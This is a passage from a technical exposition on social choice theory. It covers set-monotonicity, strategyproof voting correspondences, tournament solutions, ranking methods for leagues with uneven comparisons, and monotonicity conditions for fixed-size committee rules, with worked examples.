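Set-monotonicity implies winner-stays. Suppose x wins, but loses after passing y on a ballot. Undoing the swap lowers x, a losing alternative, so by set-monotonicity the winners stay the same. Then x also lost before the swap, which is a contradiction.

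Set-monotonicity and Maskin monotonicity are equivalent for single-winner rules on complete rankings, but neither implies the other for correspondences. The top cycle satisfies only set-monotonicity, while a rule from Maskin and Sjostrom's chapter satisfies only Maskin monotonicity. With three voters, that rule elects whichever of a and b the majority prefers, and also elects c if everyone ranks c first. On the ballots cab, cab, bca, it elects a alone. If the last voter moves c above b, only the losing alternative b falls, yet c joins a as a winner, which violates set-monotonicity.

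"Set-monotonicity" has a narrower definition in another version of *Group-Strategyproof Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, where it covers only changes in which a winner passes a loser. Changes between two losing alternatives fall under a separate condition, set-independence. Together, the two conditions correspond to the broader definition used here.

### Which rules satisfy set-monotonicity

The top cycle satisfies set-monotonicity. Every winner beats every loser, and weakening a loser cannot reverse any of these victories. It also doesn't change the majorities among the winners, so the top cycle stays the same.

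The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set also satisfy it. Both use only the majority digraph and are easiest to define when no pair ties. A set B is a covering set if, for every alternative y outside B, some member of B beats y and also beats every member of B that y beats. The minimal covering set is the smallest such set.

The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two players each name an alternative, and a player whose alternative beats the other's wins a point from the opponent. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved that when no pair ties, there is exactly one optimal lottery over the alternatives, meaning a lottery against which no alternative wins on average. The bipartisan set contains the alternatives that have a positive chance in this lottery.

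On P, both rules return a, c and d. These three form a cycle a→c→d→a, and a covers b, so they are a covering set. The optimal lottery picks each of them with probability 1/3. Since b beats c but loses to a and d, it wins against this lottery with probability 1/3.

The lottery also gives a short proof that the bipartisan set is set-monotonic. A losing alternative b has probability zero in the optimal lottery. If another alternative passes b, that alternative's average result against the lottery stays the same, because the lottery never selects b, and b's own average result can only get worse. The old lottery is therefore still optimal, and because the optimal lottery is unique, the winners are unchanged.

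For the minimal covering set, Brandt uses the strong superset property, which requires that removing losing alternatives doesn't change the winners. Any rule that satisfies both this property and winner-stays is set-monotonic. If an alternative passes a loser b, then b still loses, because otherwise undoing the swap would raise a winner and make it lose, which violates winner-stays. Removing b therefore doesn't change the winners either before or after the swap, and without b the two elections are identical, so their winners are the same.

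Brandt points out that the same property stops people from changing the result by adding or removing losing candidates. Researchers once conjectured that Thomas Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set belonged to this group of rules, but a counterexample published in 2013 disproved this.

The uncovered set fails set-monotonicity because it also compares losing alternatives with each other. Consider five alternatives with these majorities:

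| Alternative | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, d, e |
| b | c, d |
| c | a, e |
| d | c |
| e | b, d |

Here b covers d, and a covers e, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c}. Suppose e's margin over d is 1 and one voter moves d above e. Now d beats e and b does not, so b no longer covers d. As a result, d joins the uncovered set, even though the only alternative it changed places with was another loser. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are {a, b, c} both before and after the change.

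Set-monotonicity does not imply no-new-winners. When the third voter in profile Q moved c above a, the uncovered set changed from {a, c, d} to {b, c, d}. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set change in the same way. Set-monotonicity permits this because a was a winner when c passed it. If ties are broken in the fixed order b, c, a, d, then c wins before it rises and loses to b afterward. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are therefore poor choices for someone who plans to break ties this way, even though they resist other kinds of change well.

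### Set-monotonicity and strategic voting

A correspondence is Kelly-strategyproof if no voter can misreport their ranking to obtain a set they prefer under Kelly's extension. It is group-strategyproof if no group of voters can misreport together so that every member gains in this sense.

Brandt proves that set-monotonicity implies group-strategyproofness when voters have strict preferences. One proof uses an intermediate profile. Let X be the set of winners when everyone is truthful and Y the set when a group lies. Suppose each member of the group finds everything in Y at least as good as everything in X, as Kelly's extension requires.

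1. Give each member of the group a new ballot. It lists Y first, in the order of the false ballot, then the rest of X in the member's true order, and then everything else.
2. Compared with the true ballots, nothing has moved above a member of X, because all of Y was already at least as high. Only alternatives outside X have lost ground, so by set-monotonicity the winners are X.
3. Compared with the false ballots, nothing has moved above a member of Y, so by set-monotonicity the winners are Y.

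Both statements concern the same profile, so X = Y and the group has gained nothing.

Borda lacks this protection. On P1, its winners are a and d. The second voter, who ranks cdab, prefers d to a and can make d the only winner by submitting dcab. The first voter, who ranks abdc, can instead make a the only winner by submitting abcd. Copeland's rule can be manipulated in the same way on P, where a and d tie and the second voter can make d the only winner by submitting dcab.

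Another example covers most of the remaining rules. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* uses it to show that many rules are manipulable:

| Voters | True ranking | Submitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | abc | abc |
| 2 | cab | cab |
| 1 | bca | cba |

With truthful ballots, a beats b by 4 to 1, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 3 to 2. Maximin, Schulze, Kemeny, the arborescence rule, Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs and River all return a and c. If the last voter instead ranks c above b, c beats both a and b and wins alone. That voter prefers c to a, so under Kelly's extension they also prefer {c} to {a, c}.

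Brandt also proves the converse for rules based on margins, so such a rule is group-strategyproof if and only if it is set-monotonic. But this equivalence uses a broader notion of manipulation. Voters may be indifferent between alternatives, and their indifference need not be transitive. A lie counts as manipulation if it changes the set of winners to one that every member of the group finds at least as good, even if nobody strictly gains. The liars may hide or reverse a strict preference, but they may not report a strict preference where they are indifferent.

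In the five-alternative example, suppose one voter strictly prefers e to d and is otherwise indifferent. If this voter reports a tie between d and e, the margin of 1 disappears, b no longer covers d under McKelvey's definition, and d enters the uncovered set. The voter doesn't benefit from the lie, being indifferent among a, b, c and d, but it still counts as a manipulation. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer note that the uncovered set is Kelly-strategyproof when preferences are strict. Set-monotonicity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for ordinary Kelly-strategyproofness.

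Under set-monotonic rules based on margins, voters who compare sets by Kelly's extension also cannot gain by abstaining. Abstaining has the same effect on the margins as submitting a ballot on which all alternatives are tied, so a voter who gained by abstaining could also gain by submitting that ballot instead of their true preferences. Moulin proved in 1988 that voters can gain by abstaining under Condorcet-consistent single-winner rules when there are enough voters and alternatives. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set avoid this only because they may return several winners.

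### How much protection Kelly's notion gives

Kelly's extension leaves most pairs of sets unranked, so a rule can be Kelly-strategyproof even if voters have good reasons to lie. Suppose we apply the top cycle to P and everyone knows that ties go to b. The top cycle contains all four alternatives, so b wins. The second voter, who ranks cdab, can submit dcab and make d the only winner, which they prefer to b. Kelly's extension doesn't count this as a gain because the voter ranks c above d, and c was in the original set.

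This weakness is unavoidable when the tie-breaker is public. The rule and the tie-breaker together form a single-winner rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every single-winner rule under which at least three alternatives can win is either dictatorial or manipulable. Brandt acknowledges that Kelly's extension is harder to defend in positive results than in impossibility theorems, and suggests that it is appropriate when voters cannot predict how ties will be broken.

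Fishburn's extension lets voters compare more sets, so Fishburn-strategyproofness is a stronger requirement, and very few rules satisfy it. Brandt and Lederer's theorem, discussed earlier because it rules out efficiency for a large class of rules based on margins, also shows that the Fishburn-strategyproof rules in this class are exactly the robust dominant set rules.

A dominant set rule always returns a dominant set, meaning one whose members all beat every alternative outside it. The rule is robust if, whenever the set it elects on one profile is also dominant on a second, all its winners on the second profile belong to that set. Examples include the top cycle and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise returns every alternative.

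To see why robustness prevents manipulation, suppose a voter lies and the set of winners shrinks from Y to a smaller set X. The voter gains only if they truly rank everything in X above everything that dropped out. Their true ballot therefore supports X against the dropped alternatives at least as strongly as the false one does. X is a dominant set after the lie, so it beats the dropped alternatives on the true profile too. It also beats everything outside Y, because Y is dominant on the true profile. X is therefore dominant on the true profile, and by robustness the truthful winners must all be in X, which contradicts the assumption that they were Y.

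If we also assume that every non-empty set of alternatives is the set of winners on some profile, only the top cycle remains, and we no longer need to assume neutrality. A rule based on margins could use the size of each majority, but every rule that meets the conditions of either theorem has to ignore it.

The theorems depend on comparing electorates of different sizes. If the number of voters is fixed, the margins determine the capacities, so the Pareto correspondence also depends only on margins. Brandt and Lederer note that the Pareto correspondence then satisfies all the conditions without being a dominant set rule. A committee whose size never changes can therefore meet the conditions without using a dominant set rule.

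### Efficiency against strategyproofness

The table compares the rules on ballots without ties. "No" means that the rule fails for some numbers of voters and alternatives.

| Rule | Efficient | Maskin monotonic | Set-monotonic | Kelly-strategyproof | Fishburn-strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto correspondence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top cycle | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
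| Minimal covering set, bipartisan set | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Borda, Copeland, maximin, Schulze, Kemeny, arborescence | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, River | yes | no | no | no | no |

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are efficient because they choose only uncovered alternatives. So under Kelly's notion of strategyproofness and without ties on ballots, a rule based only on the majority digraph can be both efficient and strategyproof. For such rules, the two properties conflict when either assumption changes.

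Under Fishburn's notion, efficiency and strategyproofness conflict even with strict rankings. In 2016, Brandt and Christian Geist proved with the help of a computer that no rule based on the majority digraph is both efficient and Fishburn-strategyproof. Removing the dominated alternatives and then taking the top cycle of the rest avoids this conflict, but it requires capacities. Brandt and Lederer report that doing these steps in the reverse order is not Fishburn-strategyproof.

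When voters can be indifferent, even Kelly's notion is too demanding for Condorcet-consistent rules. Brandt proves this for any number of alternatives above two. With three, the proof uses nine voters:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 2 | b and c tied, then a |
| 2 | a and c tied, then b |
| 2 | a and b tied, then c |
| 1 | abc |
| 1 | bca |
| 1 | cab |

The profile treats the three alternatives symmetrically, so we can assume b is among the winners. Suppose the two voters who rank b last break their tie between a and c in favor of a, one after the other. After both changes, a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 4, so a must be the only winner. If b stops winning after the first change, the first voter gains, because b is their worst alternative and they are indifferent between the other two. If b still wins after the first change, the second voter gains by making a the only winner.

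The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are therefore all manipulable when preferences contain ties. But for set-monotonic rules, these manipulations always require a voter to report a strict preference where they are indifferent, as both voters do here.

Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer report a computer-aided result from 2022 that extends the problem to every efficient rule based on margins, whether or not it is Condorcet-consistent. Under any such rule, a single voter can sometimes gain by lying. The voter gains in Kelly's sense, which means that everything in the new set is at least as good as everything in the old one, and something in the new set is strictly better than something in the old one. The result assumes that preferences and ballots may contain ties, and that an efficient rule excludes every weakly dominated alternative. It does not hold if all preferences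 are strict, since the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are then counterexamples. The same 2022 work found that with ties, no anonymous rule, whether or not it is based on margins, is both efficient and Fishburn-strategyproof.

Rules that use capacities can satisfy both conditions in Kelly's sense, even with ties. Allan Feldman showed in 1979 that the Pareto correspondence does. But every such rule has to elect at least one of each voter's favorites, so it often returns many alternatives. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer prove a related result without assuming efficiency. If preferences may contain ties and each alternative can win alone on some profile, a Kelly-strategyproof rule must sometimes elect a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other by majority vote.

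## When some pairs are compared more often than others

Complete ballots always produce a balanced network, but many other sets of comparisons do not. Csató (2017) mentions in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* that Andre Agassi played Boris Becker 14 times but never played Björn Borg. Comparisons are also uneven when each reviewer on a panel reads only a few applications. Rules that elect the same alternatives from complete ballots can elect different ones when comparisons are uneven.

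### Efficiency without voters

Pareto dominance has no meaning in a league, because nobody votes. Arc dominance still applies, with the number of wins as the capacity of each arc. For team x to dominate team y, x must win at least as many of the matches between them as y does. Against every other team, x must also have at least as many wins as y and no more losses.

Weighted criteria can take the place of voters. Suppose x is at least as good as y on every criterion. Then x is at least as good as z on every criterion where y is, and z is at least as good as y on every criterion where z is at least as good as x. So x arc-dominates y, just as it does when x Pareto-dominates y on ballots.

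When people compare only some of the pairs, x may not arc-dominate y even if everyone who compared the two prefers x. Suppose one reviewer prefers x to y, five others prefer y to z, and nobody compares x with z. Then x does not arc-dominate y, because c(y,z) = 5 and c(x,z) = 0.

The main reason to accept arc dominance as the efficiency condition is that it follows from neutrality and no-new-winners monotonicity when we apply both to networks.

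1. Improve y until its record matches x's. That is, raise c(y,x) to c(x,y) and, for every third z, raise c(y,z) to c(x,z) and lower c(z,y) to c(z,x).
2. By no-new-winners, y still wins and no losing alternative has become a winner.
3. Exchanging the names x and y now leaves the network unchanged, so by neutrality x wins too.
4. Since x is not a new winner, it also won in the original network.

This proves arc inclusion. If the rule is also positively responsive on networks, any difference between the two records would make y the only winner after step 1. That contradicts neutrality, so y must have been losing.

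Bouyssou and Perny, in *Ranking methods for valued preference relations*, start from a similar pair of conditions for rankings. Two alternatives with identical records must tie, and a change must not move the ranking in the wrong direction. They consider both conditions hard to object to.

One objection to arc dominance is that it treats an unplayed match as neutral. If y's only match was a loss to the best team in the league, and x has not played, then x arc-dominates y. That gives teams a reason to avoid strong opponents. Still, this loss is not evidence that y is better than x, so it seems reasonable to require that y not win unless x does. Requiring y to lose outright is harder to justify on so little evidence.

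Arc dominance also applies to fewer pairs when teams have played different numbers of matches. A team that plays more usually has both more wins and more losses, and then neither team dominates the other.

### Counting wins when some teams have played more

Bubboloni and Gori give an example with three teams. A beat B twice, A beat C twice and B beat C five times.

| Team | Matches | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
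|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | −7 |

The outdegree rule counts wins, so it elects B by 5 to 4. Net-outdegree elects A. The flow rule also elects A, because there are two arc-disjoint paths from A to B and four from A to C, and no path leads back to A. Bubboloni and Gori expect most people to think that A deserves to win. Arc dominance doesn't decide between A and B, since B has more wins over C than A has.

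To see why the rules differ, let t(x) be the number of matches x has played and δ(x) its wins minus its losses. Then

wins of x = (t(x) + δ(x))/2 and losses of x = (t(x) − δ(x))/2.

Compared with net-outdegree, counting wins gives a team a bonus for every match it plays. The indegree rule, which elects the teams with the fewest losses, penalizes each match instead. In a balanced network every team has played the same number of matches, so the bonus or penalty is the same for every team and all three rules elect the same teams.

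The bonus also matters when ballots contain ties. Suppose two voters approve only a, and five approve b, c and d. Each voter is indifferent among the alternatives they approve, and among those they don't. If a tie counts for neither side, a has an outdegree of 6 and b, c and d have 5 each, so a wins with only two approvals. If a tie counts for both sides, a still has 6 but the others have 19 each. Net-outdegree elects b, c and d either way, because ties cancel. Bubboloni and Gori (2024) point out in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* that net-outdegree is the same as approval voting on ballots of this kind.

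Net-outdegree has a weakness too, because an alternative can make up for a loss to one opponent by beating another repeatedly. In the example with the reviewers, x beats y once and y beats z five times, so the net-outdegrees are 1 for x, 4 for y and −5 for z, and y wins. The five comparisons with z show that y is better than z, but they give little evidence about whether y is better than x. The flow rule elects x, because paths lead from x to both y and z and no path leads back to x.

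### Adding a win and removing a loss

With complete ballots, each new win for x over y replaces a defeat by y. In a league, gaining the win and removing the defeat can happen separately, because teams may play an extra match or the league may annul a result. The table shows how far each change moves x ahead of y and of any third alternative z.

| Rule | x gains a win over y | x loses a defeat by y |
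|---|---|---|
| Outdegree | 1 on y, 1 on z | 1 on y, 0 on z |
| Indegree (fewest losses) | 1 on y, 0 on z | 1 on y, 1 on z |
| Net-outdegree | 2 on y, 1 on z | 2 on y, 1 on z |

Neither change improves any alternative's score relative to x's, so all three rules satisfy no-new-winners for both changes. Only net-outdegree is positively responsive to both. Under outdegree, a new win makes a tied winner x the only winner, but annulling x's defeat by y leaves x tied with z. Under indegree, annulling the defeat makes x the only winner, but a new win leaves x tied with z.

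These differences affect which matches a team should want to play. If the league counts wins, an extra match never lowers a team's own score, so a team does best to play as often as possible, preferably against weak opponents. If it counts losses, a team that plays nobody is always among the winners. Under net-outdegree, such a team scores 0, and since all the scores add up to 0, the team wins only if every other team also has as many wins as losses.

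### Ties that a new win does not break

The flow rule is monotonic, but it is not positively responsive on unbalanced networks. In the earlier three-alternative network, the only positive capacity is c(x,y) = 1. If that capacity were 0, all three alternatives would win. Raising it to 1 eliminates y but leaves x tied with z. Net-outdegree then gives x, y and z scores of 1, −1 and 0, so it elects x alone.

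After this change, x also arc-dominates z. They have no results against each other, but x has beaten y, while z has not. The flow rule therefore satisfies arc inclusion but not the stronger requirement that a dominated alternative lose whenever the two records differ.

One defence of the tie is that no result connects z with either of the others. But for the same reason the flow rule always elects a team that has not played, however many matches the other teams have won. So do Schulze's rule, the arborescence rule and Kemeny's rule. Maximin returns every team in that case, because every team has a 0 in its row. These rules treat a team with no results as unbeaten, so it would be sensible to exclude such teams before applying them.

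The problem can also occur when every team has played every other. In another example by Bubboloni and Gori, four teams have these results:

| Pair | Wins of the first | Wins of the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 2 |

The flow rule elects A and C, with four arc-disjoint paths in each direction between them. Suppose C beats B any number of additional times. Every path from C to A must end with one of A's four defeats, so there are still only four. The paths from A to C do not use C's wins, so there are still four of those. A and C therefore remain tied, and A stays level with D and ahead of B. Net-outdegree elects C alone even before the extra matches.

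The bounds used earlier to prove monotonicity imply that a flow winner moves strictly ahead of each alternative it improves against, so it wins alone if it improves against all the others. Bubboloni and Gori also show that an alternative with more losses than wins is never a flow winner, and that all alternatives tie exactly when each has as many wins as losses. Net-outdegree has the same two properties.

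### Characterizing rules by how they respond

A characterization is a theorem that only one rule satisfies certain axioms. For unbalanced networks, several characterizations concern ranking methods, which order all the alternatives instead of only picking winners. The monotonicity axioms in these theorems differ in which changes must break a tie.

Bouyssou (1992), in *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations*, proves that ranking by net-outdegree is the only method that satisfies three axioms:

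- Neutrality.
- Strong monotonicity: if x ranks at least as high as y, then adding to x's wins or removing some of its losses, against any opponent, puts x strictly above y.
- Independence of circuits: adding the same amount to every arc of a directed cycle of two or three alternatives does not change the ranking.

Suppose x and y have the same net-outdegree. If we swap their names, every alternative keeps the same score. Bouyssou shows that cycles of length two and three are enough to turn any network into any other with the same scores. The ranking therefore does not change when we swap the names, and by neutrality x and y must tie. If x has a higher score than y, we can worsen x's results and improve y's until their scores are equal. They then tie, and strong monotonicity puts x ahead when we restore the original results.

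Independence of circuits is the most debatable of the three axioms. For cycles of two, it means that only margins matter. For cycles of three, it conflicts with Condorcet consistency. In the earlier profile with three ballots abc and two ballots bca, a beats b and c by 1 each, and b beats c by 5. Adding 2 to each arc of the cycle b→a→c→b makes b beat a by 1 and c by 3. The Condorcet winner changes from a to b, but the axiom requires the ranking to stay the same.

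Bouyssou also stresses that net-outdegree treats the capacities as quantities. If the capacities show only which comparisons are more credible than others, adding them up is inappropriate. Maximin and Schulze's rule may then be more suitable, since both rules depend only on the order of the capacities.

Van den Brink and Gilles (2009), in *The outflow ranking method for weighted directed graphs*, characterize ranking by outdegree with four axioms. The first is anonymity, which this section calls neutrality. The second, positive responsiveness, is the half of Bouyssou's strong monotonicity that covers new wins but not the removal of losses. The third, outflow monotonicity, requires that x not fall behind y if none of x's capacities against others falls and none of y's rises. The fourth, order preservation, requires that if x ranks at least as high as y in two networks, it also does in their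 sum.

Outflow monotonicity almost assumes the conclusion, because it makes a team's losses irrelevant to its own position. In the 2006 version of the paper, van den Brink and Gilles give an example in which alternatives 1 and 2 have identical records until 3 gains a win over 2. Outflow monotonicity requires 1 and 2 to remain level, while net-outdegree ranks 1 ahead. That requirement may be acceptable if the numbers measure separate achievements, but it is hard to accept in a league, where a defeat is evidence about the team that lost.

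González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, compare several ranking methods by their axioms instead of characterizing one. They use positive responsiveness to the beating relation, which *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) lists beside a similar condition. Under this second condition, if x ranks at least as high as y and their direct comparison changes in x's favor, x must then rank strictly above y. The flow rule satisfies this second condition but not Bouyssou's strong monotonicity, which also requires x to pull ahead of z after a win over y.

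### Consistency and cancellation instead of monotonicity

Bubboloni and Gori characterize net-outdegree in their 2024 paper without any monotonicity axiom. Their theorem concerns network solutions, which return only the winners, and uses three axioms:

- Neutrality.
- Consistency: if two networks have some winners in common, then exactly those common winners win when we add the networks together.
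- Cancellation: if c(x,y) = c(y,x) for every pair, all alternatives win.

Only three network solutions satisfy all three axioms. One is net-outdegree, another elects the alternatives with the lowest net-outdegree, and the third always returns every alternative. Under the second, winning more comparisons can make a winning alternative lose, so the three axioms alone do not make a rule monotonic. To single out net-outdegree, Bubboloni and Gori require only that the rule agree with it on at least one network where its result differs from those of the other two.

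The theorem holds on several domains, including all networks, balanced networks, and networks with whole-number capacities. It generalizes H. Peyton Young's 1974 characterization of Borda's rule and yields known characterizations of approval voting and plurality.

Outdegree and indegree satisfy consistency but not cancellation. Suppose x and y have each beaten the other once and z has not played. Cancellation requires all three to win, but outdegree elects x and y, and indegree elects z.

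The flow rule satisfies cancellation but not consistency. Suppose there are three alternatives, x, y and z. If the only result is a win for x over y, the flow winners are x and z. If the only result is a win for y over x, they are y and z. Only z wins in both cases, so consistency would require z to win alone when the two results are combined. But x and y then have one win each, and all three alternatives win.

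Consistency is attractive in a league, where the season is the sum of its two halves. But adding up results makes it hard to account for who each team has played.

### The strength of the opponents

Csató makes this difficulty precise with self-consistency, a condition that Pavel Chebotarev and Elena Shamis introduced in 1997. Suppose we can pair up the opponents of x with those of y so that, in every pair, x's result is at least as good as y's and x's opponent ranks at least as high as y's in the same ranking. Then x must rank at least as high as y, and strictly higher if any of these comparisons is strict. Arc dominance compares results only against the same opponents, so self-consistency covers cases that arc dominance leaves open.

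Csató proves that no method of scoring the players satisfies both self-consistency and order preservation, even if order preservation applies only when all players have played equally many matches. The proof uses four players:

1. In the first half of the season, the matches 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 all end in draws. By self-consistency, all four players tie.
2. In the second half, player 3 beats 1 and 2, and player 4 draws with both. Players 1 and 2 have the same results against the same opponents, so they tie, and 3 ranks above 4.
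3. By order preservation, 1 and 2 must tie over the whole season, and 3 must rank above 4.
4. Over the season, 1 and 2 drew with each other, and both lost to 3 and drew with 4. In their remaining match, 2 drew with 3 while 1 drew with 4. Since 3 is stronger than 4, self-consistency puts 2 above 1, which contradicts step 3.

All four players have played four matches, so giving everyone the same number of matches does not solve the problem. Net-outdegree ranks players 1 and 2 equally. The flow rule does too, although it counts indirect wins. If a win counts as two links and a draw as one link each way, there are three arc-disjoint paths in each direction between them.

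Net-outdegree and outdegree also satisfy independence of irrelevant matches, which means that a match between two other players cannot change how x ranks against y. A rule with this property cannot use results that show how strong x's opponents are. Csató quotes González-Díaz and his coauthors, who call it "a property one would rather not have" when players have faced different opponents. According to *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015), a condition of this kind causes no problems in round-robin tournaments.

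González-Díaz and colleagues find that estimating strengths from the Bradley–Terry model is one of the best methods they compare. The model gives each player a positive strength, and the chance that x beats y is x's share of their combined strength. The method chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If a draw counts as half a win, the method ranks player 2 above player 1 in Csató's example, because player 2 earned the same number of points against harder opponents. By Csató's theorem, a method that always takes opponents into account in this way cannot satisfy order preservation.

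The estimates may not exist if there are too few results. When A has beaten B and C and never lost, a higher strength for A always fits the results better, so there is no best value. The model still ranks A first, but it gives no estimate of how much stronger A is.

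## Choosing a committee of fixed size

So far, a rule has returned several winners only when they tied. A league that promotes two teams, or a panel that invites three applicants to interview, needs a fixed number k of winners. Whole committees can then tie, so the rule returns a non-empty set of committees, each with k members.

### Committees from pairwise comparisons

For each pair of alternatives x and y, the flow rule and Schulze's rule determine whether x does at least as well as y. Bubboloni and Gori use any such relation to choose committees of size k. The committees are the k-maximum sets, which are sets of k alternatives in which every member does at least as well as every alternative outside the set. How the members compare with one another doesn't matter. For k = 1, this is the usual definition of a winner.

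In the four-team competition from the last section, where the flow rule elected A and C, the flows from the row team to the column team are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 4 | 4 | – | 5 |
| **D** | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

Every other candidate is ahead of B, C is ahead of D, and A ties with both C and D. For k = 2, the winning committees are {A, C} and {C, D}. The committee {A, D} fails because it leaves out C, which is ahead of D. {C, D} wins even though A is a winner for k = 1 and D is not, because A only ties with D and the relation therefore doesn't require A to be seated first.

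We can find these committees by filling the seats one at a time, each time choosing an alternative that no remaining alternative is strictly ahead of. If A takes the first seat, C must take the second. If C takes the first, either A or D can take the second. This procedure can produce every k-maximum set, and there is always an alternative to choose because the flow rule's strict comparisons cannot form a cycle. Majority comparisons can form a cycle, and on profile P they have no k-maximum set for k = 1, 2 or 3.

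On P with k = 2, the flow rule returns only {a, d}, the two alternatives with the highest Borda scores. Schulze's rule puts a ahead of b and ties every other pair, so it returns {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {c, d}. Bubboloni and Gori also show that under either rule, if a network and its reversal each give a single committee, the committees differ.

### When a dominated alternative deserves a seat

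As with the earlier shortlist, excluding every dominated alternative is too strict when there are two seats. If all voters rank a first, b second and c third, b should get a seat even though a dominates it. In *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015) accept this as a consequence of fixing the committee's size.

Bubboloni and Gori therefore count how many alternatives dominate x. Suppose k alternatives arc-dominate x, meaning that each has pairwise results at least as good as x's. Then some winning committee of the flow rule omits x. If each of the k also beats x more often than x beats it, every winning committee omits x. For example, if every ballot ranks the alternatives abc and k = 2, this rules out c, which both a and b dominate, but not b, which only a dominates.

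The second claim follows from counting seats. A committee that includes x has room for at most k − 1 of the k alternatives that dominate x. At least one of them is therefore outside the committee and strictly ahead of x, so the committee is not a k-maximum set.

For the first claim, we fill the seats one at a time and choose x only when nothing else is available. Suppose some y that arc-dominates x has not been chosen. If no remaining alternative is strictly ahead of y, we can choose y. Otherwise, we move from y to a remaining alternative strictly ahead of it, and repeat until we reach one that no remaining alternative is strictly ahead of. We cannot end at x, since x would then be strictly ahead of y by transitivity. So we can always choose an alternative other than x until all k seats are full.

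(Bubboloni and Gori list other conditions under which every committee omits x. The gap described earlier in two of their conditions for the flow rule affects this result too.)

On ballots, the flow rule and Schulze's rule both satisfy a stronger requirement, inclusion applied to seats: if x Pareto-dominates y and y has a seat, then x has one too. This holds because both rules place x strictly ahead of y. On P, a is the only candidate that dominates b, so counting dominators does not rule out {b, c} for k = 2. Inclusion rules it out because it contains b without a.

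### What a rising member can expect

Suppose x belongs to a winning committee W of the flow rule, and then improves. Bubboloni and Gori prove that x still belongs to at least one winning committee. It belongs to every winning committee if, for each alternative y outside W, x was already strictly ahead of y or improved its direct results against y.

By the earlier result, x stays at least level with every alternative it was level with or ahead of. If there are m alternatives, these include the m − k outside W. We can therefore break any ties so that x comes before all of them, which puts x among the first k. If x is strictly ahead of all m − k, every winning committee includes x, because a committee without x leaves out only m − k − 1 other alternatives and so must include at least one that x is ahead of.

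The four teams illustrate both cases. D is in {C, D} but not in {A, C}. If D beats B once more, D and A remain tied, and both committees still win. If D instead beats A once more, D moves ahead of A, and {C, D} becomes the only winning committee.

With complete rankings, any improvement gives x a seat in every winning committee. Borda is positively responsive, so x's score becomes strictly higher than that of every alternative outside W.

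None of this protects the other members. Suppose the second and third voters in P each move a just above d:

| | Ballots | Scores of a, b, c, d | Borda committee for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | abcd, cdab, dabc | 6, 3, 4, 5 | {a, d} |
| After | abcd, cadb, adbc | 8, 3, 4, 3 | {a, c} |

Alternative a keeps its seat, but d loses its seat to c, even though no voter changed the order of c and d. Each voter who moved a above d gave d one point less, which let c overtake d. With one seat, Borda satisfies no-new-winners, so a losing alternative like c cannot start winning when a winner rises. With two seats, even a positively responsive rule can violate this condition.

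### Candidate and non-crossing monotonicity

Elkind and colleagues consider requiring a winning committee to go on winning whenever one of its members rises, but none of the ten rules they study satisfies this. They define two weaker conditions for a member x of a winning committee W that moves up one place on one ballot:

- Candidate monotonicity: x has a seat in some winning committee afterwards.
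- Non-crossing monotonicity: if x passed an alternative outside W, then W still wins.

Bubboloni and Gori's result is the network counterpart of candidate monotonicity. The example on P does not violate non-crossing monotonicity, because candidate a moved past d, another member of the committee.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies only one of the two conditions. It treats each voter's highest-ranked committee member as their representative, and elects the committee whose representatives receive the most Borda points in total from the voters they represent. Suppose three voters rank axcb, bxac and cxab, and k = 2. Every committee scores 7, so all of them win. If the first voter then moves c above x, the score of {b, c} rises to 8 because c represents this voter, while the score of {a, c} stays at 7 because a still represents them. So {a, c} no longer wins, although c only moved above a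 candidate outside that committee, but c still belongs to the winning committee {b, c}.

Like plurality, this rule is not a network rule, because the network does not show which voters already have a representative they like.

A greedy version of the rule fills the seats one at a time, always adding the alternative that raises the committee's score most. It violates even candidate monotonicity. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank abcd, and one voter each ranks bcda, cbda and dacb. Alternatives a and b tie for the first seat with 11 Borda points each, and the winning committees are {a, b} and {a, c}. If the last voter moves c above a, b wins the first seat outright and a wins the second, so c is no longer in any winning committee.

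*Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) studies rules that score a committee by the positions of its members on each ballot. It shows that such a rule satisfies non-crossing monotonicity if and only if it is weakly separable, which means that a committee's score is the sum of separate scores for its members. Borda with k seats is weakly separable, but Chamberlin–Courant is not.

On complete rankings, the flow rule inherits non-crossing monotonicity from Borda, but it violates the network version when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose x and y have each beaten the other once, and so have w and z. All four teams tie, so every pair is a winning committee. If x then beats z, the only winning committee is {x, y}. The committee {x, w} no longer wins, even though x improved only against z, which is outside it. This seems reasonable, since y did as well as x in their matches and w did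 only as well as z. Net-outdegree does not count this indirect evidence, so {x, w} is still a winning committee under that rule.

*The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) uses "non-crossing" for a weaker condition. If a winner x rises without passing another winner, x must keep winning, but the rest of the committee may change. Candidate monotonicity implies this condition but not the one that Elkind and colleagues use.

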